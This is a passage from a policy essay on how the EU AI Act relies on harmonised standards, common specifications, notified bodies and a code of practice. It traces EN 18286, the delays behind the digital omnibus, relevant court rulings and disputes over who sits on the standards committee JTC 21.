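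The citation makes it a harmonised standard with legal force. Authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show that its own method is good enough. National authorities can still act against a system that turns out to be unsafe, even if it follows the standard.

The European Commission's main power over the standard-setters is to refuse to cite their work, but it also tries to prevent problems earlier. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covers whether tests are reproducible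 and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.

After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or an EU country can formally object that the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This is useful if a fault appears late. However, the Commission is judging its own earlier approval, although national representatives vote on its decision.

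The Commission can also write the rules itself, as "common specifications". The AI Act allows this if the standard-setters refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work, and no acceptable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Following common specifications creates the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

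This last power matters most, because the Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. The FTC was in a similar position with the horseracing authority before Congress let it rewrite the authority's rules. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any common specifications, even though the standards were late. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. CEN and CENELEC therefore had little reason to expect the Commission to take over their work.

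### The journey of EN 18286

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete the process. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written routines for design, testing, data, incident reports and staff responsibilities.

The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, was unsuitable because its purpose and its concept of risk were too different from the AI Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and a company applying it starts from its own objectives, whereas the act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment program that rejects disabled applicants might harm them a lot while barely affecting its maker's objectives. The ruling is good evidence that the Commission doesn't approve a standard just because it is available.

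JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission first requests AI standards | May 2023 |
| Public comments on the draft | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| Commission cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The public comment dates come from Lumenova AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, and the adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. But for the next three months, companies that followed it got no presumption of compliance because the Commission hadn't cited it.

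Even now the presumption is narrow. According to Lumenova AI, it covers the act's list of what a quality management system must contain and one sentence on technical documentation. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell an inaccurate or biased product. The standards that deal more directly with the product, such as those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated.

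### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August. The Commission had made its request a year before the AI Act became law and had to revise it afterwards, which probably added to the delay. Reaching consensus is also slow in a large group. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen of JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI.

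In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments.

That was too late for the AI Act, whose main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the omnibus, attributes the delay to the late standards and to EU countries that were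 slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

A company that lawfully sells a type of high-risk system before the delayed requirements take effect can generally keep selling that type to private customers after 2027 without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore escape rules that would have covered it under the original timetable.

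*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. This is fair about the standards, since the omnibus left the method intact. It even directs the Commission to request further standards, to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws.

Postponement set a bad precedent, though it was still better than enforcing vague requirements that few companies knew how to meet. Companies whose employees sit on JTC 21 gained 16 months without the new obligations because JTC 21 was slow. That is a poor incentive even if nobody stalled on purpose. A firm promise to publish common specifications if the standards weren't ready by a certain date would have given the standard-setters a reason to hurry.

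### Two court cases

The Commission's duty to supervise private standards comes partly from a dispute about a cracked building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, and a mineral in the rock made it swell. The companies disagreed about whether the rock met a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret a document written by a private body.

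In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice decided that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal because such a standard is part of EU law. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standard-setters' work. The ruling therefore made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for the standards it cites.

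The Commission responded to the ruling by revising its requests for standards, writing guidance for the officials who check standards, and moving citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It also attributes its close involvement in JTC 21 to the ruling. These steps probably improved the standards, but the additional checks take time.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standard-setters' copyright. The Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people should be able to read the law free of charge. The ruling adds to the pressure on the Commission, because a parents' group or a university can now compare a cited standard with the law and, if it finds a gap, ask a government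 to object.

The ruling covers only standards that are part of EU law, so it wouldn't have given Hadfield and Clark free copies of ISO's AI standards. The Commission also argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court hadn't ruled on these documents either way. The public may therefore be unable to find out who argued for a standard, even though it can read the finished standard.

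### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. In January 2025 it had counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The Commission replied by citing a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's experts, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

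Neither figure is conclusive. The campaigners had to work out people's employers for themselves. The survey relied on experts to describe their own interests, and its results are on a platform the public can't access. The Commission holds no official statistics. The platform records which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another. A published list of experts' names and employers would resolve the uncertainty.

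Head counts can also mislead, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years, while a charity sends someone when it can. The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. The consumer organisation receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this has to cover all kinds of standards, from toys to lifts. The four organisations can comment and join the drafting, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

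The organisations representing small businesses, trade unions, consumers and environmental interests have some influence over the standards. A representative of small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the trade unions lead a group that tries to widen participation. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, but the environmental organisation seems mainly to observe.

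CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and public consultation on each draft. They describe the small drafting group as an exceptional measure that balances speed against inclusiveness and consensus. That trade-off is real, but organisations with only one part-time expert have the most to lose when a small group of insiders does the drafting and everyone else gets a last chance to comment.

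Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The Commission answers that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and lose much of the expertise. The EU does exclude such people from its scientific panel. Their expertise is a good reason to keep them in JTC 21, but it hardly justifies keeping their employers' names secret.

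The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but should use the means it has to encourage more transparency. This is reassuring about the procedure, but by October the Commission had cited only one AI standard, which covered management routines, a less controversial subject than bias or acceptable risk.

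### Can engineers decide what is fair?

Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, objects that the EU is, for the first time, using private standards to settle questions of fundamental rights and bias (quoted in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*). Such questions are hard to avoid because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

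Whoever picks the measure of fairness makes a political choice, as in a regulatory market. In a standard for recruitment software, JTC 21 could pick the measure itself or leave that to each company. The Commission's checklist discourages arbitrary choices, which pushes JTC 21 towards picking the measure itself.

The Commission's approval gives the choice some democratic authority, and Parliament can object afterwards. But the law only requires risk to be "acceptable", which is too vague for officials to check a standard against. The Commission could adopt Hadfield's solution by holding a public debate and then naming the measure of fairness and the limit in its request. This would be slower at the start but might save time later, because engineers would no longer have to agree on political questions before finishing a draft.

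### Notified bodies

The EU's private verifiers are called notified bodies. A national authority designates them, notifies the Commission and can suspend or withdraw the designation. The company being assessed usually chooses and pays its notified body, as the manufacturer PIP did with the firm that certified its breast implants.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the company that makes the system checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, without involving a notified body. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside check. Even then, the company can generally choose to assess itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A weak standard would therefore lower the requirements and also let the company avoid the outside check that might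 have revealed the weakness.

If a product that contains AI, such as a medical device, already needs a notified body's approval, the same body checks the AI as part of its assessment. Under the omnibus, bodies already approved for such products can assess high-risk AI without a separate designation if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Letting existing bodies do this work should prevent a shortage of verifiers, but a body that is good at judging whether a pump is sterile may know little about why a neural network fails. The authorities that approve the applications will need to check that the bodies have this expertise.

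### The code of practice

By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Instead, thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice, with comments from more than a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups. The experts published it in July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU countries, judged it adequate a few weeks later.

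Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | CEN and CENELEC | Commission | Independent experts |
| Who approves it? | Commission, by citing it | Commission, with national representatives | Commission, after consulting the AI Board |
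| Do authorities presume compliance? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does one exist for the AI Act? | One by October 2026 | None planned in February 2026 | Yes, since 2025 |

Because following the code creates no presumption of conformity, the AI Office can accept the code as a reasonable way to comply and still ask whether a particular developer has done enough. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that the code's legal effect was too limited to need one.

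The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. A developer must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It has to test the model, estimate the risks, compare them with criteria for what is acceptable, and add safeguards where necessary. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must not release the model. It also sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision.

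This looks like an outcome-based target, with acceptable risk as the outcome, but the developer also writes the criteria. The code requires these to be measurable and calls for the developer to justify them, but doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster or a limit on expected harm. It is more specific about model theft, and lists kinds of attacker, including insiders, that a developer's security must be designed to withstand. Most of the chapter is therefore a management-based rule, with some process-based rules such as deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

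The EU and Illinois both let developers choose their own thresholds, but the EU's AI Office can question whether a developer's framework is good enough, which an Illinois auditor cannot do. If the AI Office rejected one developer's criteria as too lax and published its reasons, other developers would learn something about the level of risk it accepts.

The drafters argued for months over whether to make outside testing compulsory. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, March 2025) proposed making it the default, with an exemption only if a developer couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. It compared internal testing to letting students write and grade their own exams. The final code came close to this proposal. It requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone suitable, and it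 suggests a public call lasting 20 working days. But the developer still selects the evaluator, and the code omits the accreditation scheme that the paper also proposed.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million, 300 times the maximum in Illinois. The AI Office is therefore powerful enough to make developers take a safety target seriously, but nobody has yet set one for it to enforce.
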